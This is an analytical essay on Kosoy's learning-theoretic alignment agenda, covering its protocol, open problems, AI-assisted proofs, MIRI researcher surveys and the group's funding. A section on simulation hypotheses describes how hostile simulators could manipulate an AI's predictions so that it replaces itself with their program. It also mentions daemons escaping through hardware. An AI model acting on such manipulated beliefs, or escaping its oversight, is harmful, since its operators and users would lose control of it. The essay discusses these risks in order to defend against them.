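Inferring the user's values is probably the hardest step. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI's behaviour is ideal for each of two goals, the goals must be equivalent in a certain sense. The conjecture is false as stated, although other versions might be true. Humans are also much less consistent than AIXI. If someone means to save money but keeps spending it, the AI must decide whether the person values spending or lacks self-control.

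Kosoy also acknowledges that an AI can presumably infer a goal perfectly only from a perfect agent, which would not need its help. If the agent is imperfect, the AI's mistakes about the goal might cancel out whatever it gains by pursuing the goal more effectively. She wants the AI's main advantage over the user to come from greater computing power, but she has not shown that this advantage would outweigh the mistakes.

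Some critics object that humans do not have utility functions. Kosoy replies that anyone who asks whether an AI is good or safe is already assuming that people have fairly well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though it is not perfectly well defined, because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun. But astronomers' answers hardly depend on where they draw the sun's edge, whereas a very powerful AI might create completely different futures from two slightly different descriptions of the same person's values.

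The AI also needs enough information about those values. In the discussion of the AAAI papers, somebody suggested that a trained AI might need only a short "pointer" to human values. The reply was that the pointer still has to pick out one possibility among very many, so the AI must get the information from somewhere. In Kosoy's protocol, the information would come from the user. She wants regret bounds partly to find out whether an AI could learn human values this way in a practical amount of time.

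### Hypotheses in which the AI is being simulated

The protocol must also handle a problem that Paul Christiano described. Suppose intelligent beings in another universe want to control ours, so they simulate our AI and record the simulation's output in something that is easy to describe in their physics, such as the spins of electrons. An AI that describes the world in terms of its observations needs very complicated translation rules if it is on Earth, but only simple ones if it is in the simulation. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the Earth hypothesis, the AI considers it 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely.

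The simulators can then control what the AI expects. They might make it predict that a disaster will happen unless it replaces itself with a program they chose. By the time the AI could discover that the prediction was false, the other program would be in charge. Kosoy told Filan that this seems really weird, but that she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it.

Physicalism should help because a physicalist agent does not need the complicated translation rules, so the simulation loses its main advantage. Kosoy also expects the AI and its user to agree about whether they are in a simulation. The AI observes the user closely, so simulators who want to fool it must simulate the user as well. If the user is also a physicalist agent, the user has the same reason as the AI to believe in the simulation. Kosoy generalizes this argument in the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which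 holds that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Kosoy calls an AI aligned if it maximizes the user's utility function as judged by the user's own beliefs, so it is enough for the AI's beliefs to agree with the user's, whether or not they are true. A rational user would choose such an AI because they would expect no other to do better. The AI can still know more than the user, because it can start from the same beliefs and gather more evidence.

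The argument could fail in several ways. The simulators might need only a crude copy of the user, one that the real user would not recognize as themselves. Kosoy suggests making the agent detector accept crude copies too. The user's prior might also differ from the AI's, which matters mainly because the world contains traps, mistakes that the AI cannot learn from.

An earlier version of the protocol, PreDCA, had a more direct defence. The AI would classify the agents that had led to its creation and reject any hypothesis in which some were clearly not humans, animals or earlier AIs. But Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier.

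### What is unproved at each step

| Part of the protocol | What nobody has proved | What a real system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Find the agents | That most randomly chosen programs score low, and that different versions of the measure agree | A threshold that people pass and other things in the room do not |
| Identify the user | That the causal loop picks out exactly one agent | A controlled start with one person and reliable sensors |
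| Infer the user's values | That behaviour determines a goal closely enough, even for an imperfect agent | A user with reasonably coherent values, and enough evidence about them |
| Resist simulation hypotheses | The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture | A user who reasons like a physicalist agent, from a prior close to the AI's |
| Act on the values | That a practical algorithm can approximate the ideal policy | Software that matches the theory, and hardware that its computations cannot subvert |

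The protocol is also defined for only one user. Kosoy leaves it to the reader to extend it to groups, although the choice of whose values to count, and how to weigh them, would greatly affect people other than that user.

In 2023 Kosoy expected the protocol to go through three phases and placed it in the first, an informal model. The second would be a rigorous toy model with completely unrealistic assumptions. The third would be a model that people could conceivably implement in a utopian scenario, for example if all other work on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years to get the AI running. Researchers would then have to make the assumptions even more realistic.

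Even if the protocol fails, Kosoy expects the theory of agents to help researchers analyse other proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

### The gap to neural networks

The agents in Kosoy's theory have an explicit prior and an explicit goal, but a neural network has neither. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can simply read a prior or a goal from those numbers.

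Kosoy thinks deep learning may already come close to using the prior she is looking for, which she calls a *frugal universal prior*. Such a prior would favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough to describe the real world, while letting an agent learn and plan with a feasible amount of computation. Theorists have shown that training on arbitrary data can fail even if the network can represent the right answer exactly. Yet networks learn from text, sound and images, so the real world must have some general property that makes it learnable.

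Kosoy suspects that this property is compositionality, meaning that the world consists of parts and processes that an agent can largely understand separately. Her group is working on a theory of how learning algorithms exploit it. She wrote in her funding application that this theory might explain deep learning or lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. She gives less priority to studying deep learning directly, because many academics already study it and a breakthrough could make AI more powerful.

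Even if Kosoy is right about the prior, that would close only part of the gap. A prior affects what an AI can easily learn, but it does not give the AI a goal. Training a network to predict text or earn rewards does not make it search for its user and adopt their values. Developers would have to build the protocol into the system, or show that training had produced something equivalent.

Training might also produce an agent with its own goals inside the network. One reader raised a similar concern about the shortcuts a practical AI would use to update its beliefs. Kosoy replied that the AI would instead use an algorithm that converges to the correct hypothesis "as a mathematical fact", or at least according to a well-supported conjecture. She told Petillo that theorists have some results about very simple neural networks, such as those with two or three layers. Her reply therefore works best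 if developers eventually switch to algorithms designed with the theory in mind.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also suggests that agents arising in AI systems, including language models, may eventually behave like physicalist agents. Ogren calls this idea more speculative. If it is correct, the theory would be more relevant to neural networks, but this would not give those agents human values.

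### What a checked proof would settle

A checked proof would answer part of Yudkowsky's worry that hardly anyone can tell real alignment work from bogus work. If somebody claims that a design is safe under six assumptions, a proof checker will reject any step that depends on an unstated seventh. Funders could confirm that the proof follows from its stated assumptions without relying on the judgement of Kosoy, Yudkowsky or anyone else. Researchers might also be able to use the theory to prove that a particular design is unaligned.

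But a proof checker cannot determine whether the six assumptions are true, or whether "user" and "values" in the theorem mean what people mean by those words. If the definition of the user picks out the wrong agent, the AI will serve that agent even if the proof is flawless. A checker also cannot determine whether a theorem matters. Somebody could publish valid proofs about toy worlds for years without getting closer to aligning a real AI, which is much of what Yudkowsky worries about.

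People would have to examine the assumptions behind Kosoy's protocol themselves, but according to *The hard core of alignment*, very few understand them well enough to question them. Researchers could test some of the assumptions safely, for example by checking whether the measure of agency finds the right programs in a small simulated world. It would be much harder to test whether a person and a vastly more intelligent AI will reach similar beliefs, because the test might require building the AI.

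## The agenda's output since 2018 and the time left

Kosoy named the agenda's main problems in 2018 and revised the list in April 2023, so we can compare both lists with what she and others have published since. This is a better guide to the pace of work than the number of publications, because a LessWrong post of a few paragraphs and the 83-page conference paper in which Appel and Kosoy extended their regret bounds to reinforcement learning in 2025 each count as one publication. Shallow Review's *Theory*, a directory of theoretical alignment agendas, lists six papers under Kosoy's agenda and between four and ten under each of the other eight.

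### The problems of 2018 and 2023

Kosoy's 2018 list had four parts. She wanted a definition of general intelligence in the form of a regret bound, protocols through which an AI could learn human values, and protection against "daemons", hostile agents that an AI might end up simulating as part of its own reasoning. The fourth part, which she gave low priority, was a theory of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI keeps making itself more capable. She expected the breakdown to change as she learned more, and by 2023 she had reorganized it around the defects of AIXI.

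None of these problems has a general solution yet:

| Problem | 2018 list | 2023 list | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting well in a world too complex to model | Yes | Yes | Partly solved |
| Environments that predict the agent's choices | Yes | Reported as a result | Partly solved |
| Several agents learning at once | As a test of the theory | Yes | Open, except for zero-sum games |
| Traps | Yes | Yes | Open |
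| Password-guessing problems | No | Yes | Open |
| A prior that is simple, rich and feasible to use | Yes | Yes | Open, with a first result in 2026 |
| Describing the world without privileging the agent | In a different form | Yes | Partly solved |
| Goals about things the agent never observes | No | Yes | Partly solved |
| What an imperfectly rational agent values | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Learning values by handing control to a human adviser | Main method | No | Dropped |
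| Hostile simulation hypotheses | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Daemons that escape through the hardware | Yes | In passing | Dropped as a separate problem |
| Recursive self-improvement | Low priority | Within another problem | Open |

The clearest progress is on worlds too complex for the agent to model. In 2018, Kosoy proposed giving an agent incomplete models and judging each by its worst case. She and Appel published infra-Bayesianism in 2020, and she proved regret bounds for bandits in her thesis of May 2024. The extension to reinforcement learning followed in April 2025, and in October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for one particular kind of bandit. Getting from the basic idea to an algorithm that is both provably good and fast therefore took about eight years. Some of that delay was deliberate, because Kosoy had planned to work out how much data an agent needs before addressing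 computing time.

The pace looks better from 2023 onwards. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* named four follow-up problems to the thesis, then in preparation, and papers from 2025 and 2026 made progress on three of them. Kosoy later noted that, on one of the three, she and Appel had done better than the problem required. This is a good record for such a small group, and it supports her statement that progress has been good for the hours people have put in. But the four problems belong to one of the 18 research directions she numbered, and many of the others have no published solution.

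Kosoy's notes also show that other academics had already done some of the work. One kind of environment she had proposed studying was already in the literature under another name. She also wrote that Dylan Foster and colleagues had made significant progress on another direction without her knowing, and Appel and Kosoy then built their 2025 paper on Foster's theory. So outside research can advance the agenda, at least where its questions overlap with ordinary learning theory. But few academics are likely to work on how an AI should identify its user.

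### Problems that have hardly moved

In 2018, Kosoy's main answer to traps was to have the AI hand control to a human adviser whenever it was unsure whether an action was safe. The AI would learn which actions were safe by watching the adviser. The same method was supposed to deal with hostile simulation hypotheses. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was on Earth or in a simulation would hand over control when the difference mattered. It would then see the adviser behave as people on Earth do and reject the simulation hypothesis.

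One reader objected that the adviser would have to understand what the AI was doing. If the AI was halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an adviser who knew nothing about reactors could not safely take over. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI would have to continue when it was in charge. The reader replied that this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent, itself a hard problem. By 2023 the method was no longer among her research directions, and Physicalist Superimitation had replaced it as the proposed protocol.

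The same reader doubted that learning theory was the right tool for traps, arguing that humanity dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and has so far avoided nuclear war, by thinking ahead rather than by trial and error. Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start, and that an agent that already knows enough to avoid nuclear war doesn't need to experience one. She wanted to formalize the kind of world in which agents reliably learn enough about each trap before they reach it. The reader found this question interesting but expected that our world was not like that.

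Kosoy's later approach is the *metacognitive agent*, which can run programs and learn from their outputs. Running a program is usually harmless, so such an agent could learn about computation by trial and error, then apply that knowledge when planning in a world where errors are fatal. In a later review of her 2023 overview, she called this framework increasingly important but said an in-depth analysis was still pending.

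The search for a usable prior has only recently produced a result of the kind Kosoy wants. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives fast algorithms for predicting highly repetitive sequences. One of her measures of repetition is the smallest number of rules needed to build the sequence, where each rule either writes one symbol or joins two strings from earlier rules. For example, we can write 0, write 1, join them into 01, and then double the result twenty times. These 23 rules produce a sequence of more than two million symbols. The maximum number of mistakes the algorithm can make depends on the number of rules, so the algorithm makes few mistakes on a sequence like this one.

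When she announced the paper, Kosoy conceded that the most serious criticism of the agenda was the gap between its theory and practical algorithms. Until then, she wrote, all the agenda's models had been either simple toys or impossible to compute. She considers the new paper the first major advance towards closing the gap, although it covers only sequences with no randomness and an agent that takes no actions. Asked how well the paper's algorithm predicts text, she said she had not tried it, and that any decent text predictor would have to handle randomness.

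Kosoy plans to handle richer kinds of structure, then extend the results to infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning, metacognitive agents, and finally physicalist agents. At that point, she wrote, the road to a full solution of technical alignment would be open. She gave no dates for these stages. The first will take at least three papers, of which she has published one, so by her own account much work remains before researchers can finish the protocol.

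### A group of two or three

Kosoy has been trying to recruit people since at least 2022. In March of that year she advertised for someone to help explain infra-Bayesianism, and in April for a mathematician. In September she announced a prize through the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), where she directs AI research. In October 2023 she advertised a track at MATS, the training programme that Matolcsi had attended, and MATS's *Agent Foundations* page lists her as the mentor. She had her lectures to the winter 2024 cohort recorded so that others could learn from them. In February 2025 she asked who would be interested in a mentorship programme on the agenda, and in January 2026 she invited applications for her mentorship.

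CORAL consisted of Kosoy and Appel when Kosoy applied for money to hire a third researcher for about a year. In the application, she listed three ways the project might fail, including finding nobody suitable and hiring someone who lacked the skill. Vinayak Pathak, her co-author on the October 2026 paper, gave CORAL as an affiliation, so the group has had at least one more contributor since the application.

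Several people outside this core have also produced results. In May 2024, Hanna Gabor, one of Kosoy's MATS scholars, published a theory of how several infra-Bayesian agents might reach a bargain. Kosoy now considers it the most promising approach to groups of agents. Ali Cataltepe, another scholar, studied computing time in one of Kosoy's proposed languages for hypotheses. Gergely Szűcs applied infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics and then studied goals about things an agent never observes. In 2025, Ogren wrote up the repair to physicalism that lets an agent prefer that some programs not run.

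Aryal and colleagues, a team of fifteen, used the published theory to build the first infra-Bayesian learning agent in software. They worked through a mentorship programme called SPAR, separately from Kosoy's group, CORAL. They found that most existing work on infra-Bayesianism was theoretical, and their own agent handles only problems in which its actions don't change the situation it faces next.

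### Whether more researchers would help

This record supports Kosoy's claim, against Soares, that people can work on the agenda's problems in parallel. Gabor didn't have to wait for Cataltepe, and neither had to wait for Appel's regret bounds. Kosoy wrote in her later review that there were still more well-defined problems than researchers, and that the number of competent researchers was the bottleneck.

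The word "competent" is a partial concession to Soares, because extra researchers could achieve little even in a programme with plenty of separate problems if very few people can solve them or if training newcomers takes up most of the founders' time. After more than four years of advertisements, prizes and mentoring, nearly all the agenda's main technical papers still have Kosoy or Appel as an author. Low pay, the small number of posts or the difficulty of the mathematics might explain this, but only the last would support Soares.

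Some of the work also has to happen in order. Kosoy expects that if the separate directions succeed, researchers will have to merge them into one theory, and she gives the alignment protocol second priority until the foundations are much further along. As an invented example, suppose the agenda needs 40 researcher-years of work, ten of which have to happen one after another. Two people would finish in 10 + 30/2 = 25 years and ten people in 10 + 30/10 = 13 years, but no number of people could finish in less than ten. Kosoy could therefore be right about most of the work, and extra people might still not bring the solution in time.

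A larger group would probably make noticeably faster progress, though the gain would be less than proportional to its size. Nobody has tested this, because the agenda has never had a large group.

### 2031 and 2032

Kosoy forecast in 2021 that people would more likely than not have a pretty good theory of deep learning within a decade, or by about 2031. The MIRI researchers who answered a 2023 poll gave a median forecast of about 2032 for AGI. These dates might suggest that the theory will arrive about a year before AGI.

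But Kosoy's forecast was about a theory of deep learning, not alignment. Such a theory might reveal the prior she is looking for, which would help with one of the five key problems in her 2023 list. It would not enable an AI to identify its user or learn what that person values. Her plan for getting from theory to a working system includes solving all five problems, turning the protocol into a realistic mathematical model, and learning from other sciences how well the model's assumptions hold. Engineers would then have to build the system. Some of these steps can overlap, but a forecast for part of the first step is little help in predicting when the last will end.

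The dates are also imprecise. "More likely than not" and a median both leave a large chance that the event comes much later, and AGI is as likely to arrive before its median date as after it. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that its median date, as seen from 2023, is 2032. Then the chance that it has not arrived is 50% by 2032, 25% by 2041 and 12.5% by 2050. If the agenda produced a usable solution in 2041, it would have about one chance in four of being early enough, which is low but much better than one would guess from comparing 2041 with 2032.

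Combining Kosoy's date for a solution with the MIRI leaders' date for AGI puts the two close together, which neither side predicted. If Kosoy is right that several decades remain, a solution in the 2040s might well be in time. MIRI's leaders expect AGI sooner and have much less hope for theory.

Kosoy ended her 2023 overview with "See you all in 2028" and added the footnote "I hope". She wrote in the same paragraph that there was perhaps not much time.

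### AI that proves theorems

Since then, AI has become good enough at mathematics to affect the agenda's pace, and Kosoy's group already uses it. Kosoy and Pathak say their paper came out of a few months of research that included many brainstorming sessions with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. They proved the hardness results and the weaker regret bound mostly themselves, with the models helping to find relevant literature. GPT-6 Astra then found the stronger bound. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs from the researchers' notes, over many rounds of correction.

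In this case the AI improved an answer to a question that people had already made precise. Many of the agenda's open problems are already that precise. For example, Kosoy has proposed several ways to measure how much a program behaves like an agent and asked whether they all give roughly the same score. An AI might settle this, and even a negative answer would be useful, because finding a false conjecture early keeps people from building on it. Her conjecture that ideal behaviour determines an agent's goal turned out to be false as stated.

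Other problems have to be stated formally before anyone can use a theorem prover on them. The Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, for example, still needs definitions of "similar priors" and "most of their evidence." AI may help write these definitions too, but a proof checker can't verify that they are the right ones.

One reader of the 2023 overview argued that people who want to automate alignment research rarely think hard about what the automated researchers should do, and that solving Kosoy's problems might be one of their main tasks. If so, her list of well-defined problems has become more valuable, because AI could relieve the shortage of competent mathematicians. Another reader thought theory starting from AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automating research.

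The same technology could also speed up dangerous AI development, because AI companies can use it in their own research. Any speed-up that the MIRI researchers did not allow for in 2023 would be a reason to expect AGI earlier than their median date.

AI helps the agenda finish first only if it speeds up the agenda more than it speeds up AI development. Suppose that at their old pace, the agenda needs another 20 years and dangerous AI is ten years away. If AI doubles both speeds, the solution takes ten years and dangerous AI arrives in five. Now suppose that half of the agenda's work is proving theorems, and that AI makes this half ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest. The agenda then needs 1 + 10 = 11 years, and dangerous AI still arrives in five. For the agenda to finish first, the researchers would also need to get much faster at choosing definitions and checking assumptions,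 or governments would need to slow the development of dangerous AI.

There is some reason to hope that AI will speed up mathematics more than AI development, because a proof needs no new data centre or long training run, and a computer can check it at once. However, AI companies can use their best models for their own research before anyone else can, and they have far more people and computing power than CORAL.

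The agenda could also reduce the time it has left. Kosoy has suggested that her work on repetitive sequences might eventually lead to a practical way of building AI without deep learning. She hopes such AI would be easier to align, but its algorithms might be just as useful to developers who ignored the alignment theory. In 2023 she wrote that researchers working on deep learning theory need the discipline to withhold results if necessary, and that other parts of the agenda might carry the same risk.

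## Polls and recorded disagreement among MIRI researchers

Nearly all the pessimism described so far comes from Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon, who set MIRI's strategy. Two polls and a few remarks by named people give some idea of what MIRI's other researchers thought. Those who answered the polls were pessimistic too, but some gave humanity a much better chance than Yudkowsky did. The manager of MIRI's research programme also publicly objected to the new strategy.

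### The 2021 survey

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They included MIRI's research team, people who had recently left OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university institutes and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Forty-four (about 38%) replied, and Bensinger published the results in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021).

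Both questions asked for the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less" than it might have been. In the research question, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the misalignment question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

Bensinger explained "enough" research by asking people to compare our future with that of a similar world that had made a huge effort. The example was a world where 10,000 top researchers, running as emulated brains on computers, work on AI safety for 200 years of their own time before anyone builds AGI. That is two million researcher-years, which would take Kosoy's group of two or three people roughly 700,000 to a million years.

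Five respondents said they worked at MIRI:

| Research question | Misalignment question | Respondent's comment |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 66% | Developers may not use a solution, competition may punish those who do, or there may be no solution |
| 50% | 70% | Had in mind "much better" research, not an ideal effort |
| 80% | 70% | Much depends on whether "wanted" refers to people's present values or their values after reflection |
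| 96% | 98% | None |
| 98% | 96% | Misalignment answer would be about 85% if disasters caused by deployers who didn't care were not "unintended" |

The five answers to the misalignment question were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, with a median of 70% and a mean of 80%. For the question about too little research, the median was 80% and the mean was 70%. The medians among the 22 respondents who named another organization were much lower, at 26% for misalignment and 12.5% for too little research.

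People found it hard to guess these results. In the discussion of *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, one forecaster expected people at MIRI to put the risk from AI at about 50% on average. Bensinger, on the other hand, had overestimated how worried other researchers were. He predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI and four other organizations would give a probability above 10% to something close to the research question, but only 11 of the 19 who fitted that description (58%) did.

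### Did everyone at MIRI put success below 5%?

After Yudkowsky posted "Death With Dignity" in April 2022, some readers wondered how far the rest of MIRI agreed with it. Bensinger replied that not everyone on the research team put humanity's chance of success below 5%, and cited the five answers to the misalignment question. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed this reply before it appeared.

The five respondents' answers imply chances of 34%, 30%, 30%, 4% and 2% that misaligned AI won't ruin the future. The small sample doesn't matter here because a single exception refutes a claim about everyone.

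These figures are upper limits on the chance of success, because the future could also go badly for other reasons, such as somebody deliberately misusing an AI that does exactly what they want. The respondent who answered 80% to the research question and 70% to the misalignment question must have had some other kind of disaster in mind, and so left at most a 20% chance of success. But to put success below 5%, any of the three less pessimistic respondents would have had to add more than another 15 percentage points for disasters that neither question covered, and none of them mentioned any.

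The answers are also not estimates of the chance that everyone dies. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe, but one reader pointed out that some people would call a future with 90% of its possible value a win. A respondent who used Bensinger's threshold could give a high answer while expecting humanity to survive.

Kosoy's reported estimate of a 30% chance of success would have fit with the three less pessimistic answers. However, her estimate was apparently about her own agenda, while theirs covered every way things might go well, including a halt to AI development or alignment turning out to be easy. A colleague could have put the risk at 70% and still thought her agenda had almost no chance of success.

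The survey is much less informative about the average view at MIRI. Seventeen of the people who received it worked there, and we don't know the views of twelve of them. The team's mean answer to the misalignment question would be 24% if all twelve had answered 0% and 94% if all had answered 100%, though neither extreme is realistic. Bensinger warned that people's opinions may have affected whether they replied. Some of the twelve may have replied without naming an employer, as 17 respondents did.

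The published data don't show whether the two answers near 100% came from Yudkowsky and Soares. It's also unclear whether Kosoy, as a research associate, received the questions.

### What more research could achieve

The research question has more to do with Kosoy's hopes, and a high answer to it implies some optimism about research. A respondent who answers 98% thinks that our future will almost certainly be far worse than that of the world with 10,000 emulated researchers, which makes sense only if those researchers would probably make things go much better. Three of the five MIRI respondents answered at least 80%, so they seem to have thought that enough research could help but doubted that humanity would do it.

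That is some support for the claim that people can solve alignment, but not for the claim that they will solve it in time. Two million researcher-years is such a generous allowance that the answers don't show much confidence in small groups working for a few decades. The emulated researchers would be faster than ordinary people but not necessarily more intelligent, so someone who gives a high answer may think that people need more time without thinking that they need better brains.

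The respondent who answered 26% and 66% was pessimistic for different reasons, attributing at least 40 percentage points of the risk from misaligned AI to causes other than too little research. According to the respondent's comment, researchers might solve alignment but developers might implement the solution poorly or not at all. Aligned AI might always be less capable, so competition would favour unaligned AI. Or alignment might be impossible. The first two worries would apply even if Kosoy finished her theory, since someone would still have to persuade AI companies to use it.

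The thought experiment confused some people. The forecaster who guessed 50% for MIRI argued that 10,000 researchers with 200 years would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical. They would then move on to moral philosophy, political science and governance, perhaps while pretending it was all technical research. If that work counts, a high answer partly reflects what the respondent thinks philosophers and political scientists could achieve.

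Many respondents also said that their probabilities were unstable. One, from outside MIRI, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. The ten-point difference between MIRI's medians on the two questions is therefore too small to interpret.

### The 2023 poll on when AGI will arrive

In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. MIRI reported a median of 9 years (2032) and a mean of 14.6 years (about 2038). One researcher expected AGI to take 52 years (about 2075).

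That one answer raises the mean a good deal. MIRI didn't publish the number of respondents, but if there were twelve, their answers would add up to about 175 years, and the other eleven would average 11.2 years. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical MIRI researcher expected. The outlier still matters, because a 52-year wait would give a programme like Kosoy's far more time than most of her colleagues thought it had.

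There is no good evidence that the outlier was Kosoy, although she also expects a wait of several decades. MIRI didn't identify the respondents or say whether the poll included research associates, and many other people have long timelines.

In this poll, the researchers gave only dates for AGI, not how likely they thought it was that alignment would be solved by then. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years could still agree with Yudkowsky that people must become smarter before they can align it, while someone who expects it in nine could think a breakthrough likely in five. The 2021 survey asked how the future would turn out but not when AGI would arrive. Both sets of answers are anonymous, so nobody outside MIRI can match them to see whether the researchers with short timelines were also the most pessimistic.

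### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart managed MIRI's research programme, according to Harlan Stewart, who ran the institute's newsletter. In a footnote to the January 2024 strategy update, Thiergart disagreed with the decision to put policy and communications ahead of research.

Thiergart agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation. But she thought MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research, and she wanted to keep a substantial focus on it and hire more people for empirical work. Much of this research would support regulation, for example by working out how to write scientifically sound safety standards that rely on measurements. She considered such questions a priority for at least the next one or two years.

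Thiergart also disagreed about the audience. MIRI planned to take its arguments to the public, often in philosophical form. She thought stronger technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, were needed more, and that MIRI should aim them at governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers in AI companies. She thought influencing the companies and building a consensus among researchers was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

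Her dissent is good evidence that the new strategy was controversial within MIRI, since she managed the programme that was losing priority. It is weak evidence of optimism about alignment, because she didn't write that researchers would solve the problem in time, and most of the work she proposed would be useful even if they didn't. She suggested, for example, using MIRI's experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for regulators. A partial theory of agents might be enough for that, whereas Kosoy needs a much more complete one to prove that an AI is aligned.

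### Differing levels of hope

When Bourgon noted in the update that hope in research varied within MIRI, he didn't say who was more hopeful, or how much more.

In a comment on MIRI's LessWrong update, Bensinger suggested that a breakthrough in alignment might surprise Soares less than it would surprise Yudkowsky, and added that some others at MIRI were "much more optimistic than Nate". This is second-hand, but Bensinger had no obvious reason to exaggerate his colleagues' optimism. In the same comment, he wrote that he was comfortable relying on the premise that people won't solve alignment in time, and that without that premise he would be much less keen on government intervention.

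Bensinger's 2022 reply about "Death With Dignity" helps explain how MIRI could adopt a pessimistic strategy even though not everyone there was equally pessimistic. He wrote that a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence on decisions, thought humanity's chance of success was very low. The leaders' estimates had also changed over time. In 2014, the *Financial Times* reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to Bensinger, Soares's estimate of humanity's chances later rose to at least 10% for a while, after a conference in Puerto Rico where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It fell again when politics got worse and he decided some of the important people at the conference understood less than he had thought.

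Still, when Bourgon became chief executive, he answered a question about low morale by saying that people at MIRI were, on average, pretty pessimistic about humanity's chances and that most had become more so over the previous few years. He also said that Soares and Yudkowsky showed their despair openly, which had been rough for the organization. Outsiders who judged MIRI by these two, its best-known writers, were therefore hearing from people who were unusually pessimistic and unusually open about it.

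In 2023, Bensinger wrote that, as far as he knew, other MIRI researchers were more optimistic than Soares and Yudkowsky about some of the institute's technical work, but he did not say which. At the time, MIRI was supporting Scott Garrabrant's research on agent foundations and had three full-time staff continuing part of the 2017 engineering programme, so these researchers may have been optimistic about either of those projects rather than Kosoy's agenda.

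## Funding, affiliation and freedom to disagree

MIRI began paying Kosoy in 2015 and was still one of her funders after its leaders had lost most of their hope in alignment research. Her work cost MIRI little, and she built a group with other funders. None of the published accounts by Kosoy, Bourgon, Bensinger or Thiergart describes pressure to share the leaders' views.

### A paid research associate

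MIRI's research associates were mostly unpaid collaborators before 2015. After raising $632,011 in the summer of 2015, in its biggest fundraiser up to then, MIRI made the role a paid one for researchers at other institutions who would spend a significant part of their time on its projects. *2015 in review* (Bourgon, 2016) lists Kosoy among seven associates who had made significant contributions, so her pay probably started in the second half of 2015. The review doesn't give the amount.

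MIRI thought well of Kosoy's work at the time. Bourgon described her theory of "optimal estimators" as a large, separate body of work on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet. For example, someone who can't compute the millionth digit of π might give a 10% chance that it is 7. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, investigated MIRI's research in 2016, mainly through detailed reviews of individual papers. MIRI sent it the five recent results it considered particularly noteworthy, including one by Kosoy.

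### Older than the 2017 agenda

MIRI directly funded Kosoy's research for several years, as a commenter wrote in a 2023 forum discussion. The commenter also wrote that the research "came out of the 2017 agenda", which seems to be wrong. The programme MIRI began in 2017 was a mostly secret engineering project, and Kosoy did not know MIRI's secrets. She was already developing optimal estimators in 2015 and posting the results on a public forum for alignment researchers.

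Optimal estimators are distinct from the learning-theoretic agenda, which Kosoy first set out in 2018, but the two are connected. Logical uncertainty is still one of the things she hopes to explain, now through her theory of metacognitive agents. Her complaint that MIRI had mostly ignored learning theory also suggests that the agenda did not come from MIRI's own plans.

The commenter may have meant only that MIRI's expansion after 2017 helped pay for her work. MIRI's spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to $6.1 million in 2019, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. If her work was instead an offshoot of the 2017 programme, which Soares declared largely a failure, it might have failed for the same reasons.

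### When the payments ended

MIRI does not appear to have announced whether or when it stopped paying Kosoy. In December 2024, its team page still listed her as a research associate, but the page is unreliable. It also listed Garrabrant and Abram Demski, two of MIRI's agent foundations researchers, as full-time staff, months after the agent foundations team had left. A new member of the communications team at MIRI (2024) admitted that a page, apparently this one, was out of date.

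Kosoy's application for money to hire a third researcher is better evidence, because she lists MIRI in it among the funders of her group's spending over the previous year. The application is undated but was online by March 2026. The project that became CORAL started in the second half of 2023, so if she was describing a full year of its spending, she wrote the application in the second half of 2024 or later. MIRI's money was therefore probably still supporting her at some point after the middle of 2023, more than a year after Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity".

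MIRI's tax return, *Form 990* (2025), suggests that MIRI did not pay Kosoy directly in 2024. MIRI had to report its foreign activities by region and listed only one, a contractor elsewhere in North America who did administrative work for $117,221. It listed none in the Middle East. Its grants totaled $280,536, including $119,058 for research, and all went to individuals in the United States. Kosoy may have been spending an earlier grant from MIRI, MIRI may have paid her again in 2025, or the money could have reached her through another organization.

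### About $400,000 in a year

Kosoy wrote that the group had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She named five funders:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner of a draw decides where it goes
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- MIRI
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund

MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund gave their money to Kosoy personally, not to CORAL. She did not say how much each funder gave.

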